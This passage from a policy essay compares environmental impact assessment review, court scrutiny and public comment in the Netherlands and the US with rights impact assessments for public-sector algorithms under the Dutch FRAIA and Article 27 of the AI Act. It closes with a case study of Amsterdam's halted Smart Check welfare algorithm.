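This is evidence of learning, but it comes from volunteers' own accounts, given after hours on the exercise, and nobody compared the volunteers with teams that had held an ordinary project meeting. The conversation also seems to have worked least well where the documents were weakest. Interviewees told Blijden and colleagues that mixed teams did reasonably well on the earlier parts, but that in the human rights part people soon reverted to their own organisation's interests, and sometimes turned more readily to how the algorithm would benefit rights.

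Unless a team records its discussion in detail, even a good one cannot help a caseworker who joins the municipality two years later or a household that wants to know why an investigator has come. If the team discussed the false alarms among people born abroad but wrote down only "bias discussed", its successors will have to discover those errors again.

### What the first Article 27 assessments will look like

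In environmental practice, checklist compliance arose because authors had an interest in the outcome, text was easy to copy, and readers mostly checked whether anything was missing. The first two causes apply fully to Article 27. The third depends on the regulators that receive the results. With a fixed template, they will notice a blank box at once, but an unsupported answer only if they know the AI system.

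The first assessments will therefore probably be more complete than the FRAIAs but not much better argued. Deployers will describe their procedures and the period of use well, but they will write less convincingly about specific harms, especially to rights other than privacy and equal treatment, and about what they will do if those harms occur. Municipalities that buy the same product will submit much of the same text, some of it written by the supplier. The documents will stay short unless courts examine them closely.

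The Dutch sample is too small to support more than moderate confidence in this prediction. Independent reviewers could test it by applying the Dutch grading to a random sample from the first year. The prediction would be wrong if at least three-quarters of the answers about specific harms were complete and gave reasons drawn from the deployer's own use of the system.

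## Who checks the assessment: reviewers, courts and the public

A team faces no consequences for an unsupported answer unless someone outside the team reads it and can act on it. In environmental practice, that reader may be an independent expert, a judge or a member of the public. The Netherlands relies unusually heavily on experts, and the United States on courts.

### The Dutch review commission

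Laeven (2012), in *EIA/SEA quality review in the Netherlands*, describes the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment (NCEA; in Dutch, Commissie mer) as an independent expert body with a statutory basis since 1987. Authorities may ignore its advice. For each case, the NCEA forms a working group of a chair, a technical secretary and several experts from a pool of several hundred. For the bypass, it might choose a hydrologist, a noise specialist and a wetland bird expert.

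An authority can ask for advice at two main points. At the scoping stage, the group recommends which alternatives and effects to study. Once the report is public, the group has about six weeks to check whether it contains the information officials need to give the environment full weight in their decision. The group does not judge whether the road is a good idea. According to the Commissie mer's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), 168 experts worked on 155 pieces of advice in 2025, 56 of them on scoping.

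The reviewers nearly always find something missing. The 2017 figures come from the NCEA's *Advisory reports in the Netherlands*, and the 2018 to 2021 figures come from *Monitoring mer 2021* (Onneweer, 2022), a study for the infrastructure ministry.

| Year | Lacked essential information at first review | Still lacked it after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 70% | 20% |
| 2018 | 47 of 70 (67%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
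| 2019 | 44 of 48 (92%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| 2020 | 42 of 53 (79%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| 2021 | 79 of 87 (91%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| 2025 | 62 of 68 (91%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |

The first column makes many of the reports look worse than they are, because a single essential gap puts even a long report in it. The worsening trend is harder to dismiss. Plans are vaguer than projects and harder to assess, but reports on plans alone made up about half of the total in both 2018 and 2019, so they do not explain the jump between those years. Nitrogen emissions may explain part of it. In May 2019 the highest Dutch administrative court struck down the national scheme for permitting these emissions near protected nature, so many projects needed new calculations. The NCEA's *Fall in number of advisory reports continued in 2019* names effects on protected nature sites as a common gap that year. The reviewers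 may also have become stricter, or authorities may have begun to submit reports that they expect to correct after the reviewers find the problems.

The ministry took a milder view, telling parliament in its *Reactie op brief Commissie voor de m.e.r.* (2020) that most of the reviewed reports were in order. This was defensible for 2018, when 42 of 70 reports passed, 23 at once and 19 after repair. By the same count, only 14 of 87 passed in 2021 and 9 of 68 in 2025. These totals are approximate because some of the repaired reports were from an earlier year.

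They also leave out repairs that the authorities never sent back for review. Onneweer interviewed the authorities behind 20 such reports from 2021. They said they had followed the advice fully in 12 cases, partly in four and not at all in four, but nobody checked this against the documents. Those who had rejected some or all of the advice saw no point in asking for a second review, because the NCEA would find the same gap. Several added that a second critical review would look bad and make it harder to proceed. A voluntary second review therefore tends to miss the reports that most need one.

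Since January 2024, authorities have not had to ask the NCEA to review most project reports, though they must still do so for plans. The NCEA had objected that the government is the proponent of many of the complex projects concerned. According to its *Jaarverslag 2024* (2026), 101 of the 155 requests for advice that year were voluntary, though most concerned scoping or an interim check. In the Dutch Senate's *Verslag van een nader schriftelijk overleg* (2026), the government promised an evaluation of the change for autumn 2026. No national register records the reports that skip the review, which makes the change harder to evaluate.

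The reviewers' influence depends partly on publicity. In May 2025 a national newspaper reported that a government study of nuclear waste was so poor that it had to be redone. A year later, NL Times' *Independent panel says Schiphol impact report understates airport's harm to residents* (2026) covered a critical review of the report meant to support a limit of 478,000 flights a year. Publicity also puts pressure on the reviewers. In March 2025 the newspaper *Trouw* published an accusation that the NCEA had given in to Schiphol over one of its reviews.

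Reviewers also have influence through the courts. At a committee meeting in June 2026, a senator asked whether anyone enforced the duty to assess. According to the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een mondeling overleg* (2026), the state secretary replied that an authority could have to redo the work after a legal challenge. An objector can show a judge the NCEA's published criticism, so its advice, though not binding, may still lead to an authority losing its permit.

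### The hard look

NEPA does not mention lawsuits. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that judges would enforce the act's procedures strictly. Courts came to ask whether an agency had taken a "hard look" at the environmental effects of its plan.

A judge who applies this standard reads the agency's file and checks whether the agency considered the relevant effects and reasonable alternatives, answered serious objections, and explained how the evidence led to its conclusion. The judge does not recalculate noise levels or choose a route. Suppose a hydrologist comments that the bypass would drain the wetland. The agency may lose in court if it ignores the comment, even if the hydrologist is wrong, but it will probably win if it explains, with measurements, why the water level would hold, even if other hydrologists disagree.

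The threat of a lawsuit can make an agency do work it would otherwise skip, as the Makah whaling case suggests, but it also encourages padding. Suppose leaving out a minor topic carries a 5% risk of losing a lawsuit, which would delay the project by 24 months. The expected delay is 1.2 months, so a chapter that takes two weeks to write is worth including, even though it will probably never matter. An agency that reasons this way about 20 topics adds 40 weeks of writing.

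The Supreme Court accepted this main argument against outside checks in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal railway regulator, had prepared an environmental impact statement (EIS) of about 3,600 pages (Orrick, *The Supreme Court Issues a Major Course Correction*, 2025). An appeals court still found it inadequate, partly because the Board had not done enough to study the extra oil drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other.

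On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to none. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that the lower court had not given the Board the substantial deference that NEPA cases require, and that the Board did not have to study other projects separate in time or place. The Court called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the outcome on the narrower ground that the Board could not lawfully have rejected the railway because of what others did with the oil.

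Judges can still reject an impact statement that ignores an obvious effect of the project itself, but they should now rarely second-guess an agency about how much detail is enough. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, a judge who finds a statement faulty and orders more analysis may leave the project's approval in place in the meantime. This may matter more than the deference, because agencies feared delay most.

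Critics of litigation have a strong argument, because a lawsuit can delay a wind farm as easily as an oil railway, and even agencies that nobody sues write their assessments with a judge in mind. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), an article in the Cato Institute's review of the Supreme Court's term, argues that lower courts enforced NEPA's procedures much more strictly than the Court itself, which has never ruled for a challenger under NEPA. In the Dutch Senate meeting, another senator complained that assessment procedures often delay projects of national economic importance.

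Deference can also lead agencies to leave out useful analysis. If it reduces the risk of losing in court in the invented calculation from 5% to 1%, the expected delay falls to about a week, and the agency will drop the two-week chapter. It will do so whether the chapter is padding or would have revealed a serious problem, because the risk of losing differs little between the two. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, also remarks on how suddenly the Court came to regard sweeping deference as a "bedrock principle". A year earlier it had told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what statutes mean. The Court distinguishes such legal questions from an agency's judgement about facts, but in NEPA cases the two are often hard to separate.

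### American rules after Seven County

The Council on Environmental Quality has also removed the central regulations that had governed how agencies carried out assessments since 1978. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order under which the Council had issued them. The Council concluded that without the order it might lack the authority to bind other agencies. Its interim rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), took effect on 11 April 2025, and the final version followed on 8 January 2026.

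NEPA remains in force, but in what the law firm Pillsbury describes as a decentralised system, objectors have to know the particular agency's rules. According to Harvard EELP's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*, the Council issued non-binding guidance in September 2025 telling agencies that they need only consider the action at hand, in line with *Seven County*.

Congress has mainly tried to shorten the process. A law of July 2025 lets a project's sponsor pay a fee of 125% of the assessment's expected cost in return for a deadline of one year for a full environmental impact statement. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed its version of another bill, the SPEED Act, which gave opponents 150 days to sue and restricted who could do so.

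### Comments from the public

The withdrawal of the regulations also shows the limits of public comment. The Council on Environmental Quality reports about 108,385 submissions in its final rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). Roughly 90,123 were form letters from organised campaigns, and about 457 were unique. The Council changed nothing in response, because no number of objections could give it legal authority that it lacked. But the interim rule took effect 15 days after the comment period closed, and some commenters called the exercise meaningless.

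Comments on a road are more likely to contain something the agency does not know. The resident who pointed out that the bypass would cut a school off from half its pupils told the engineers something they had overlooked. But most people first hear about a project when the draft report appears. By then, Steinemann found, planners have often dropped the alternatives that the public might have suggested. Taking part also requires free time and some confidence in dealing with officials. A campaign group can help by supplying a form letter, but additional copies of the same letter give the agency no new information.

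Dutch reviewers could pass local knowledge on to the authority with their own assessment of it. But they consider the public's submissions only if the authority asks, even though doing so costs nothing extra and usually takes about three weeks. In 2019, just over half of authorities asked. The national government hardly ever did, except for large energy projects.

In the United States, comments have mattered partly because of the courts. The agency has to respond to them, and opponents usually cannot raise a point in court unless they raised it at this stage. The agency can therefore read a well-argued comment as a warning of a possible lawsuit. If judges now accept less thorough responses, comments also lose some of their influence.

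### Who reads a rights assessment

A good FRAIA discussion leader will notice that the lawyer has not spoken or that the team has avoided a question. But nobody outside the team is required to check whether the answers are true. In the invented municipality, an independent reviewer would ask for the model's false alarms broken down by country of birth, and would not accept a sentence about the yearly correction of the population register instead. The discussion leader can ask for the same breakdown but can't insist on getting it.

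An Article 27 assessment goes to the market surveillance authority, but the article does not require the authority to read or approve it. The authority may investigate, and other provisions of the AI Act give equality bodies and similar institutions access to documents kept under the Act. A well-staffed regulator could read a random sample of assessments every year and demand the evidence behind them.

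Dutch environmental supervision shows what may happen if the regulator waits for complaints instead. Provinces supervise how municipalities apply the assessment rules, and a national inspectorate supervises the provinces. Onneweer's team interviewed all 12 provinces and the inspectorate. All of them assumed that the bodies below them did their work properly, and acted only on a complaint or a sign of neglect. Eleven provinces and the inspectorate had seen neither in recent years, so they had taken no action. In the remaining province, journalists asked whether a data centre that used a lot of water should have had a full assessment. The province found no neglect, because the municipality had carried out a screening and concluded that none was necessary. The province had confirmed that the screening took place, which is much easier to check than whether its conclusion was right.

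The penalties are also uncertain. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act lists the duties for which a deployer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover. The list includes the deployer's general duties under Article 26 but not the assessment under Article 27. Each country must set its own penalties for breaches of duties not on the list, and may decide whether and how far to fine public bodies.

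It is equally unclear who could go to court. Dutch administrative courts hear appeals against decisions. A household that loses its benefit could appeal and argue that the municipality prepared the decision carelessly because its assessment ignored a known source of discrimination. But most of the harm in the example falls on the 800 households that the original model selects by mistake. An investigator visits them and finds everything in order, so the municipality has probably made no decision they could appeal against. They could complain to the municipality or the market surveillance authority, or bring a civil case, which is expensive.

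Organisations can sometimes sue on behalf of such people. A coalition that included civil-rights groups and a trade union sued over SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined personal data to find possible fraud. In 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the system's legal basis, finding that the law did not fairly balance fighting fraud against respecting private life, partly because outsiders could not verify how the system worked. The ruling is encouraging for future claimants, but it did not concern the quality of an assessment. Nobody yet knows whether a court would stop an otherwise lawful system because its Article 27 assessment was poor, as an American court could stop a road over a poor environmental assessment.

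### What affected people can see

A benefit recipient who wants to know about the model could start with the Dutch Algorithm Register. An entry normally describes what the algorithm is for, its legal basis, the data it uses, how a person can intervene and which impact assessments the organisation has done. It usually only names the assessments, so a reader can learn that the municipality completed a FRAIA but not that the team only half answered the question about bias. Registration is voluntary, so the model may not have an entry.

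Public bodies that deploy a high-risk system will have to register its use in the EU database and include a summary of the findings of their Article 27 assessment and of any data protection impact assessment (DPIA). This is more than the Register requires, but the deployer writes the summary, and it will contain no false-alarm rates if the full document has none. Entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public part of the database. Banks and insurers do not have to register as deployers, so their customers may see nothing about the assessments.

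Both registers also depend on people looking for a system they may never have heard of. Somebody who lives beside a planned road will see surveyors or read about it in the local newspaper, but a household that the model selects sees only an investigator at the door. The AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system is used to make or support decisions about them, with exceptions for law enforcement. This requirement lets the household learn that a system exists, but gives it no right to see the assessment.

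Consultation before use is even weaker. It is optional in the FRAIA, and Article 27 of the AI Act doesn't mention it. A recital of the Act does suggest that deployers could, where appropriate, involve representatives of the groups concerned. Benefit recipients are harder to consult than people who live near a planned road, because they live all over town, may not know one another, and may be afraid to criticise the office that pays them. A municipality could instead consult a clients' council or a debt-advice charity. It would need to do so before inviting bids, and to show them the error figures rather than a general description.

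Without outsiders, the organisation's own view tends to prevail, as it did in the human rights part of many of the Dutch assessments.

### The power to define an impact

Andrew Selbst, whose 2017 proposal drew on NEPA, later became more doubtful about how much an assessment could achieve. The 2021 article *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* distinguishes two aims. An assessment should make developers consider a system's harms early enough to prevent them, and it should create a record from which the government can learn how to regulate. The first aim depends on the good faith of organisations with other priorities. Companies want to make money and avoid liability, so their lawyers may discourage staff from recording problems that a claimant could later use. Managers may also reduce the law's broad purpose to a routine they can complete and measure, as they have often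 done with privacy rules.

Selbst still supports assessments, because even a disappointing one may reveal how an organisation makes its choices, and because professional standards for testing and documenting models could make good work more common. But the record can inform policy only if people outside the organisation can read it. A FRAIA that a municipality keeps internal cannot do this, and it is of little use to the team either if they did not take it seriously.

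The argument needs some adjustment for public bodies, which don't seek profit. But an alderman who has promised savings has a similar reason to avoid bad news, and a written warning can be embarrassing if journalists obtain it. A team that expects outsiders to read everything may therefore write more cautiously. That is a reason to let teams keep rough notes of their discussions private, but not to withhold the test results.

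*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), by Metcalf, Moss and others, argues that people construct impacts rather than simply discovering them. They do so within a relationship where one party must answer to another. The party that can demand an explanation, judge it and impose consequences strongly influences which harms become impacts. Road noise became a measured impact because residents, regulators and courts could insist on it. A harm may never be measured if nobody with power asks about it.

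The Dutch evidence fits this argument, since organisations wrote better about privacy, where a regulator can fine them, than about other rights. In the invented municipality, officials would count the files they stored for too long, because a regulator might ask about them, but they might not count visits to households that had done nothing wrong. If a council of benefit recipients could send the assessment back, officials would probably put the number of these visits on the first page. The argument has a limit, since the model makes 360 false alarms among people born abroad whether or not anyone defines them as an impact, but these false alarms can influence the decision only if somebody counts them.

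Deployers are much more likely to neglect Article 27 assessments than to produce defensive paperwork as American agencies do, because they do not yet face a real risk of losing in court. Even with expert reviewers and courts, about nine in ten Dutch environmental reports had an essential gap at first review. In the first year, regulators will probably question fewer than one in ten of the assessments they receive, and the first close outside examination of a bad system will tend to come from a journalist, an auditor or a claimant after it has harmed people. Regulators could test the first part of this forecast by publishing how many assessments they received, read and sent back. Confidence in the forecast is moderate, because a few well-funded authorities could behave quite differently from the Dutch provinces.

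### A review commission for algorithms

The Netherlands could give rights assessments the kind of reviewer that environmental reports already have. For the benefit model, a working group might consist of a chair, a secretary, a data scientist, an equality lawyer, a former caseworker and someone who has lived on social assistance. It would advise in about month 5 of the municipality's 18-month purchase, before the tender documents go out, and again in month 16, when the test on old files is finished. Six weeks for each round would add little to the schedule, particularly if the municipality prepared its tender during the first round.

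Besides the completed form, the group would need to see the test data and run the model, or have somebody run it for them. Environmental experts can compare a report with maps and published research, and visit the site, but reviewers of a model have no comparable way to check an assessment without this access. Municipalities would have to secure it in their contracts, because a supplier may otherwise refuse, citing trade secrecy. For systems that use sensitive personal data, the reviewers would also need a legal basis and a secure place to work.

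Experience with environmental assessment suggests several further conditions. The commission should publish its advice, and the municipality should have to explain publicly any departure from that advice. If the commission finds that essential information is missing, a second review should be compulsory, since authorities that reject the advice rarely return voluntarily. The second review should also be free, because a few of the authorities Onneweer interviewed gave cost or time as a secondary reason for not returning. The commission's budget should not depend on how many municipalities hire it, and its members should not work for the suppliers.

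The commission could not review everything. At the NCEA's pace of 155 pieces of advice a year, reviewing each of the 1,424 algorithms in the Register once would take more than nine years. It could manage the 30 systems that central government classed as high-risk in 2024, since two rounds of advice on each would come to 60 pieces. For municipalities, it could review a widely sold product once and then check only what differs from place to place, such as local error rates and what happens to a household after selection. It should also review a few randomly chosen systems that their owners consider harmless, because otherwise the owners' classifications would determine which systems are reviewed.

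## Whether the assessment changes the decision

Reviewers and courts can make a proponent write a better assessment, but the proponent may then build the project as originally planned. Authorities rarely refuse a project because of its EIA. More often they change the project, usually modestly, for example by adding a noise barrier or scheduling earthworks outside the nesting season.

### Studies of EIA's influence

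In the 1990s, Christopher Wood and Carys Jones examined 40 British planning decisions on projects with an EIA and described EIA's effect on the decisions as gradual rather than revolutionary. Matthew Cashmore and colleagues reviewed the international research in 2004 and also found that EIA had limited influence on the design and approval of projects. They attributed this mainly to assessments that were carried out in parallel with the real decision-making but did not inform it.

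Emerson and colleagues compare two American studies that reached opposite conclusions. Ginger and Mohai (1993) analysed several hundred environmental impact statements on protecting land as wilderness, and found that the process had little effect on what agencies decided. Ruple and Capone (2016) examined 16 statements on oil and gas projects, and found that the expected environmental damage fell substantially between the draft and the final version. Who makes the decision may partly explain the disagreement. Congress has the final say on wilderness, whereas the agency responsible for an oil and gas statement also decides on the project, so it can act on what it learns.

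Comparing drafts with final versions can be misleading. Suppose the engineers' first sketch of the bypass would destroy 12 hectares of wetland. An ecologist persuades them to reduce this to nine before the draft appears, and comments on the draft bring the final plan down to eight. The comparison would show a saving of one hectare, although the process saved four. If the engineers knew that an EIS was coming and never drew the 12-hectare route, even their sketches would not reveal the effect. The comparison can also overstate the effect, because a department that expects to make concessions could publish a ten-hectare draft while always intending to build the eight-hectare version. The road might also have shrunk without any EIS because of a lower traffic forecast.

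Projects that proponents abandon early are even harder to trace, because they never reach a decision that researchers could count. Refusal rates therefore probably understate EIA's influence. Nobody knows by how much, so EIA's defenders can make this argument without having to show how large the effect is. In surveys, practitioners consistently call EIA valuable, but many of them earn their living from it, so their answers do not settle the question either.

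According to Bond and colleagues, EIA's supporters have never been able to show that it is worth the time and expense. That failure has political consequences. In 2023 the UK Parliament gave ministers the power to replace the EIA regulations in England with another system. EIA may still be useful, but if it often overturned decisions, researchers would probably have found clearer signs of this after fifty years.

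### The specialists inside the agency

In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, the political scientist Serge Taylor argued that the lasting change in these agencies came from the specialists they hired to write their environmental impact statements. Biologists and archaeologists joined organisations that engineers and foresters had dominated, and could raise problems while plans were still being drawn up.

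These specialists had no veto. On this account, they would have had much less influence if outsiders had been unable to sue. A biologist could warn the engineers that ignoring a stream might mean a year in court. The outsiders in turn relied on the specialists' analysis for their arguments.

Dutch public bodies have made a small start on the staffing. Two of the organisations in the Hooghiemstra evaluation were recruiting data ethicists. After the earlier pilots, some organisations planned to train their own staff, while others wanted to keep using outside guidance. Straatman and colleagues suggest a government-wide pool of trained discussion leaders for smaller bodies. A pool would improve the sessions, but its members would leave afterwards, and Taylor's specialists mattered because they stayed. A municipal ethicist also lacks the biologist's best argument, the threat of a lawsuit, because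 managers have little reason to fear one over a poor FRAIA. The memory of the benefits scandal may partly make up for this.

### Informed harm and forbidden harm

NEPA allows an agency to fill in a wetland once it has properly studied it. Other environmental laws may forbid this, as when the Army Corps refused Connecticut a permit for its expressway, but they protect particular things, such as wetlands or rare species. Rights law, by contrast, requires a justification for every interference with a fundamental right, and a disproportionate interference is unlawful however well the municipality has documented it.

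The law also treats compensation for environmental harm differently from compensation for discrimination. A highway department that destroys two hectares of wetland can often make up for it by creating four hectares elsewhere. Because each household has its own right to equal treatment, a municipality cannot make up for discriminating against one household by treating another especially well, or by spending the recovered money on debt counselling.

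The two versions of the invented benefit model, with and without the gaps in the population register, illustrate the difference:

| | Original model | Without register gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayments found | 200 | 180 |
| False alarms, total | 800 | 820 |
| False alarms, born in the Netherlands | 440 | 656 |
| False alarms, born abroad | 360 | 164 |
| False alarms per 100 correct files, born in the Netherlands | 5.7 | 8.5 |
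| False alarms per 100 correct files, born abroad | 18.8 | 8.5 |

In total, the original finds 20 more overpayments and bothers 20 fewer households whose files are in order, so an official who simply added up benefits and burdens would choose it. It failed the rights test because it achieves those totals by placing far more of the burden on people born abroad.

A procedure that resembles EIA can blur this distinction. In the last part of the FRAIA, Gerards and colleagues tell the team to translate the algorithm's goals and the affected rights into "interests" and picture them on a pair of scales. Cost savings, efficiency, environmental impact and the organisation's own convenience go on the same scales. This makes it easy to include harms that no right covers, but it also presents discrimination as one disadvantage among several.

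The order of the questions should prevent this, because a team whose algorithm fails the suitability or necessity test has to stop before the balancing test. But as the ten graded FRAIAs showed, teams often leave the necessity test unfinished. When a team hasn't properly examined the alternatives, an algorithm that should have failed earlier can reach the balancing test and pass it.

The treatment of remaining risks causes a similar problem. In their guidance, Gerards and colleagues give the example of an American language model trained on data of unclear origin. Some risk of bias always remains, and the responsible official decides whether to accept it. An alderman can accept uncertainty about matters such as a possible budget overrun, but has no authority to waive a resident's right not to suffer discrimination. This limit is missing from the part of the form where the official records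 the decision.

### Proportionality as a form of balancing

A defender of the scales could rightly reply that lawyers also weigh interests when they judge proportionality. Gerards and colleagues note that few rights are absolute, and accept that weighty public interests could justify even the blood-donor algorithm, which interferes seriously with privacy.

But the lawyer's weighing has limits that EIA lacks. The municipality has to justify the interference, so serious doubt about whether an intrusive model works counts against using it. A realistic, milder alternative can rule out the model before anyone weighs its benefits, whereas a highway department may name the least harmful route in its record of decision and then build a different one. Some interferences, such as profiling by race, are almost never acceptable, however much money a municipality might recover. A court can also rule that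 the municipality struck the wrong balance, while an American judge reviewing an EIS cannot reject a road for being harmful.

The limits help only if the team applies them. When officials set the weights themselves and nobody checks the result, a proportionality test can become the kind of trade-off that an EIA permits. Bond and colleagues worry about such trade-offs in environmental practice too, because politicians who face an election every four or five years tend to favour short-term benefits. They propose combining a shorter EIA with firmer rules on how much harm is acceptable, which would bring environmental decisions closer to rights law.

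### What a FRAIA's result means

According to Straatman and colleagues, if a FRAIA finds that an algorithm is unnecessary or harms rights disproportionately, the organisation has reason to revise it or stop, but a positive finding does not automatically mean that the organisation should go ahead. This is sensible, because a few hours of discussion can reveal a fatal flaw but cannot rule one out. They write that the FRAIA "does not test; it facilitates", and they consider it insufficient proof that an algorithm meets the rules.

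The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Some organisations already require a completed FRAIA before they deploy certain algorithms, and a manager may take its completion as permission to deploy. The flowchart in the 2026 version adds to the problem. Gerards and colleagues consider a FRAIA "successfully completed" when the team has answered the questions sufficiently and the weighing of rights comes out positive, so a team that correctly rejects a model has not successfully completed its FRAIA.

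It is also unclear who must act on a negative result. Some organisations in the pilots had not considered beforehand why they were doing a FRAIA. Straatman and colleagues report that this left several questions open, including who had ordered the assessment, who would receive and own the document, and whether anyone would use it for a go or no-go decision. They think the assessment can play an important part in such a decision when a project is nearly finished. The 2026 guidance tells organisations to settle in advance who runs the assessment, who ensures that the action points are carried out and how the document is kept up to date, but it does not require the responsible official to follow the advice.

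Nobody seems to have counted how many FRAIAs ended in a decision to drop the algorithm. The ten graded documents cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because organisations chose which ones to send in, and a project that stopped halfway may never have produced a complete form.

European law seems to leave a public body free to decide against deploying AI. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, an article in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*, argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so national authorities may require a stricter assessment. It also argues that a provider cannot use EU law to challenge an authority's decision not to deploy AI. That freedom would not release a municipality from a contract it had already signed.

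### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check, which Amsterdam began designing in 2019, is the best-documented case of a Dutch decision to stop a welfare algorithm. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is the main account, written by reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model and ran their tests on data it could not legally share.

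Normally a caseworker reads each new application for social assistance and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check would replace the caseworker in choosing which applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, and estimated that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) stresses the aim of preventing debt, since recipients have to repay benefits they were not entitled to.

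The developers used a model whose scores people can explain, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city completed a FRAIA, a DPIA and other risk analyses. It also planned to train staff not to trust the score too readily. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

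The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates, first saw the plan in autumn 2021. Its objections led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 the council still argued that the experiment affected fundamental rights and was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It asked the city to stop, but the city continued.

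In May 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, and investigators rechecked those it flagged without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the first model's treatment of Dutch and other nationals in four ways:

| First model | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
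| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Roughly half of the applications behind these figures did need investigating, so the percentages are much higher than they would be for ordinary applicants. The city wanted to spread needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who needed no investigation, the gap was about 70%. But a larger share of the model's flags were wrong for Dutch applicants. A city can therefore make the same model look better or worse by its choice of measure. If the groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, the measures cannot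 all be equal across the groups unless the model raises no false alarms.

The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few public bodies do, and found that they disproportionately affected women and Dutch nationals.

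The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western nationality. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. The two groups' shares of false alarms became almost equal, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that equal results by nationality could still hide unfairness towards groups such as women with a migration background.

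Amsterdam then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The city council did not hear about the pilot until March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it. The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the Algorithm Register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

The city had promised in the register that the model would treat groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics, select better than staff and cause fewer needless investigations. In the pilot, it flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding the right ones. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, so the earlier bias had reversed. The reporters also found more false alarms among applicants with children, a group the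 city had not checked.

Lighthouse Reports plausibly explains why the model flagged too many people. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model's threshold was probably too low. The city could have raised it. Nobody has convincingly explained why the bias reversed.

The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a model that had shown such bias, and that other parties would rightly have objected. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

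### The assessment or the pilot

The city stopped because of the pilot's results. It had already done its FRAIA by then, and no published evidence suggests that the assessment team advised against the model. The register links to the DPIA but not to the FRAIA, so outsiders cannot see what conditions the team set. The team may have recommended the bias test or the pilot itself, in which case the assessment contributed to the decision to stop.

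The Participation Council had reached the right answer 20 months earlier, without any test data. It had asked whether checking every applicant in this way was proportionate when so few committed fraud, a question that a FRAIA should answer. The city treated the Council's objection as advice about the design and changed the variables. This resembles the usual result of an EIA, in which objections alter the project but the authority still approves it.

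An alderman decided to stop the model, although the team had seen the same results and wanted to continue, so measurement alone didn't stop it either. The alderman had to answer to a council in a country that had just been through the benefits scandal, and the reporters had requested the city's documents in January 2023, before the pilot began. An official under less scrutiny might have granted the team the extra year.

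It is unclear whether stopping made the process fairer. Amsterdam returned to selection by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The pilot also exposed real applicants to the risk the city was trying to measure, so a live trial is a poor substitute for asking beforehand whether the model is justified.

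One case is little evidence of how often this happens. Smart Check became known because the city was unusually open and went as far as a pilot. Newspapers would not have reported on a municipality that quietly dropped an idea after the first FRAIA session, and studies of EIA miss early withdrawals for the same reason.

### How often to expect a refusal

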